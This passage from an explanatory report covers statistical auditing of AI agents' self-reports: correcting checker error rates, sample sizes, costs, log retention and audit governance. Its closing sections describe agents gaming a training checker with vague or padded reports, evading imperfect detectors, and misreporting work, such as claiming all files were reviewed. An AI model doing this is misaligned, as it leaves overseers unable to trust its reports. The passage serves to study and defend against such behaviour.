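In the table above, the checker flags 19.2% of claims when the true share is 20%, and 3.9% when the true share is 2%. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such errors in medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction in a few steps.

Let *p* be the share of claims that the checker flags, θ the true share of unsupported claims, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Every flagged claim is either an unsupported claim that the checker caught or a supported one that it wrongly flagged:

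*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives:

*p* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × θ + (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

If FaithDetector flags 6% of an agent's claims, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.978 − 1) / (0.870 + 0.978 − 1) = 0.038 / 0.848, or 4.5%. For this checker, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 14.5% and too low when it is above. The formula corrects only the overall rate and can't identify which flags are false alarms.

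If the checker flags fewer than 2.2% of claims, the formula gives a negative number, because the checker should falsely flag 2.2% even when every claim is accurate. This can happen because the sample is too small or because the checker makes fewer false alarms on these sessions than it did in testing. The correction is also useless for a gate that flags nothing, like the one on the ordering agent, because the result would be the same whether defects were rare or common.

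The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the checker's error rates. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which the researchers estimated from 32 people without HIV. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

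Having the judge check more reports doesn't solve this problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. In one example, narrowing the confidence interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 hand-labelled answers, however many the judge scores. They suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the judge's errors on those to decide how to divide the remaining labels. When unsupported claims are rare, most of the labels should go to supported claims, because the judge's accuracy on those then matters most.

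#### Error rates for one agent may not fit another

Suppose two agents each make unsupported claims 5% of the time, but one writes in a style that lowers the checker's specificity from 0.978 to 0.95. The checker flags 6.4% of the first agent's claims and 9.1% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the checker's error rates on the first agent's claims gives 5.0% and 8.1%, so the second agent looks much less reliable than it is.

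*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case from a comparison of two language models on biology questions. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Auditors should therefore hand-code a subsample for each agent they compare.

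### How many reports to sample

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its agent has cut the share of affected reports from 10% to 5%. The usual formula for the number of reports needed from each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 5%, *n* is about 430. If a customer only wants to test whether one agent exceeds a fixed limit of 5%, and its true rate is 10%, *n* is about 185.

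Both figures assume perfect coding. If an automated judge flags 90% of affected reports and 12% of the others, true rates of 10% and 5% will appear as 19.8% and 15.9%, which are harder to tell apart. The same formula then gives a sample size of about 1,500 reports from each version.

Counting claims instead of reports makes a sample look larger than it is. Claims in the same report come from the same agent and session, so one mistake often affects several of them. In the sample that Yang and colleagues annotated, about 21% of claims were unsupported. If every report had six claims and they failed independently, 76% of reports (1 − 0.79^6) would contain at least one unsupported claim, but only 37% did. Differences in report length may explain part of the gap, but the unsupported claims were concentrated in a minority of reports.

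Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of claims per report and ρ is how similar claims in the same report are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the same). A ρ of 0.5 would roughly fit the figures above. With six claims per report, the design effect is then 3.5, so 600 claims from 100 reports carry about as much information as 171 independent claims.

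A more direct method is to resample whole reports many times and see how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews of 82 papers, resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also drew new values for the judge's error rates, so its margins of error cover uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's error rates.

### How much time it would take

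The following estimate is for 100,000 sessions a month. The times for judging and hand-coding a report are based on the registry-comparison program by Ying, Ninan and colleagues. The other figures are guesses.

| Step | Number | Assumed time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on every session | 100,000 | 1 second | 28 machine-hours |
| Judge on the random sample | 2,000 | 2 minutes | 67 machine-hours |
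| Judge on sessions the rules flagged | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 100 machine-hours |
| Hand coding of the subsample | 400 | 30 minutes | 200 person-hours |
| Second coding of a fifth of those | 80 | 30 minutes | 40 person-hours |
| Human review of the most serious alarms | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 person-hours |
| Disputed codings | 20 | 1 hour | 20 person-hours |

The human work adds up to 310 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. This total depends mostly on the time per report. If coding or reviewing an agent's report took two hours, well within the range for COMPare's trials, the total would be 1,180 hours, or more than seven jobs. Coding all 100,000 reports by hand at half an hour each would take more than 300 people.

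The amount of human work hardly depends on the number of sessions. An audit of a million sessions could still use a sample of 400 hand-coded reports, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample. Estimating separate rates for ten agents would take ten samples.

Machine time is easier to add because many copies of the judge can run at once. A company could also use a word-counting classifier like Advani's to pick extra sessions for the judge. The classifier could scan all 100,000 sessions in two minutes, while a single call to a judge takes roughly four seconds.

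### Logs and privacy

Kirgis and colleagues say the log of an agent evaluation should contain everything the agent received, including its instructions and tools; every message, tool call, result and error; and the final answer, with the grader's input, rubric and decision. They warn that it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent received, because its instructions often come from several places, such as the model's developer and the surrounding software. For an audit of reports, the log must also include the records of any helper agents, the times and software versions, and a copy of the affected files as they were when the agent reported.

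Logs have to be kept at least until the audit is finished and the deadline for disputing it has passed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the automatic logs of systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months. Drawing the random sample as sessions end and keeping full records only for sampled and flagged sessions would limit storage, but nobody could later investigate a complaint about any other session.

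Logs can contain passwords, customer records and private code. SWE-chat's creators used software to remove personal information and credentials before releasing it. Researchers must accept conditions to access the dataset, and people can ask for their data to be removed. Companies that can't publish their logs could anonymise them and give independent evaluators controlled access, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest.

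Redacting a log can remove evidence an auditor needs. If every password is replaced with the same placeholder, the auditor can't check whether the agent changed the right one. Giving each password its own label ("password A", "password B") would hide the secret and still let the auditor follow it through the log.

### Who should run the audit?

The company that operates an agent has the logs and understands the system, but it also has an interest in a low rate of discrepancies between the agent's reports and its actions. It could host the data while an outside auditor draws the sample, sets the coding rules in advance and publishes the result whatever it is. If the company could veto publication, the auditor would be in a similar position to COMPare, which sent its letters to the journals that had published the trials, and those journals could refuse to print them.

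An auditor might also prefer a judge from a different developer than the agent's, though there is little evidence that this matters. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge seemed slightly stricter with the model from its own developer, but the comparison involved only 14 items. Hand coding a subsample for each agent would reveal a bias in either direction.

The audited company needs a way to challenge mistakes, as COMPare's critics could using its public coding sheets. An auditor of agents could send the company each disputed claim with the code assigned to it, the rule applied and the relevant part of the log, and give the company a fixed time to reply. A coder who had not seen the first decision would then code the claim again. To overturn a code, the company should have to produce a record from the session, not a later assurance that the software works.

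Challenges can also bias the rate, because a company will dispute codes that make its agent look bad and ignore errors in its favour. If the auditor corrects only disputed codes, the rate can only go down. The auditor should also recheck a random sample of undisputed codes, and publish the rates from before and after the challenges.

#### Existing requirements

Medicine already requires this kind of comparison. Cochrane reviewers must check the trials they include for significant differences between registration and publication, according to *Bern-Based AI Tool for more reliable research*, uniAKTUELL's interview with RegCheck's developer Jamie Cummins. Cummins says they rarely do because it takes so long. RegCheck is due to become part of INSPECT-SR, a tool for assessing the quality of such trials, which should make the rule easier to follow.

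Rules for AI agents are less developed. The AI Act's provisions on logs require companies to keep records but not to compare them with what an agent told its user. Kirgis and colleagues report that several prominent leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish logs alongside scores, so outsiders can make the comparison. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to publish logs by default when they release a model. A customer could go further by requiring an audit in the contract and specifying the sample size, the measure and who codes the reports.

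### What happens if developers train agents on the checker

A developer with a good checker will be tempted to use its score as a reward in training. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. For example, a checker could refute almost nothing in the statement "I worked through the configuration and made improvements."

Something similar happened when Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded models for long answers in which a judge could verify every claim. On a test of answers based on a supplied document, one model's share of correct claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but its average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Readers got about six correct claims per answer instead of 12. The researchers tried three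 ways to keep answers from shrinking, and each had drawbacks.

Models can also raise their scores by adding true but irrelevant facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with five published methods for making answers more factual. On a common set of tests, none was significantly better overall than the original model. One method produced one-word answers to questions that called for long ones. Another rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained claims irrelevant to the question. An agent could similarly pad its reports by listing every file it opened.

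A reward for relevance might help. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding accuracy alone made claims more accurate, but a judge preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain in accuracy, and the judge then preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. Amatya and colleagues saw no comparable gain with a reward of the same form, though they trained for only a tenth as long.

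These experiments involved answers to questions, so they show only what could happen to agents' reports. Yang and colleagues expect the same problem and warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

#### Possible safeguards

One safeguard is to score disclosure. The grader starts from the list of requested items and checks whether the report gives the correct status of each. Suppose a user asks for a review of ten files and the agent reads seven. The grader could give one point for each file whose status is correct, nothing for a file the report leaves out, and minus three for a false statement:

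| Report | Penalty for false claims only | Score for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all ten files." | −9 | −2 |
| "I worked through the configuration." | 0 | 0 |
| Names the seven files read and the three not read | 0 | 10 |

If the grader only penalises false claims, a vague report scores as well as an accurate one. The disclosure score distinguishes them, but it must be kept separate from the score for the work itself, or the agent could make up for skipping files by admitting it. Scoring disclosure also requires a clear list of what the user asked for, which many requests don't provide. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of score in training coding agents.

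OpenAI has tested a related idea, the separate confession described earlier, which is rewarded only for honesty. Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is the best strategy as long as the judge recognises an honest confession more often than it accepts a false one. They also caution that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about, but not to things nobody thought to ask about. A list of requested items would supply some of the missing questions.

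As another safeguard, the developer can hold back a second checker, built on a different model and never used in training. If scores from the training checker improve while those from the held-back checker and the human coders stay the same, the agent has probably learned only how to score well on the training checker. The developer should also track how many checkable claims each report contains and how many requested items it mentions, since a sudden drop in either would suggest that reports are becoming vague. This approach is also untested for agents' reports, and it stops working if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the held-back checker gives good scores, because that checker has then become part of the training.

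Even if the agent doesn't evade the checker, the checker becomes less useful for training as the agent improves. Once only 2% of claims are unsupported, more than half of FaithDetector's alarms are false, so an agent penalised for each alarm would be penalised mostly for accurate statements. A developer could have people confirm alarms before they count, or stop using the checker as a reward at that point and keep it for audits.
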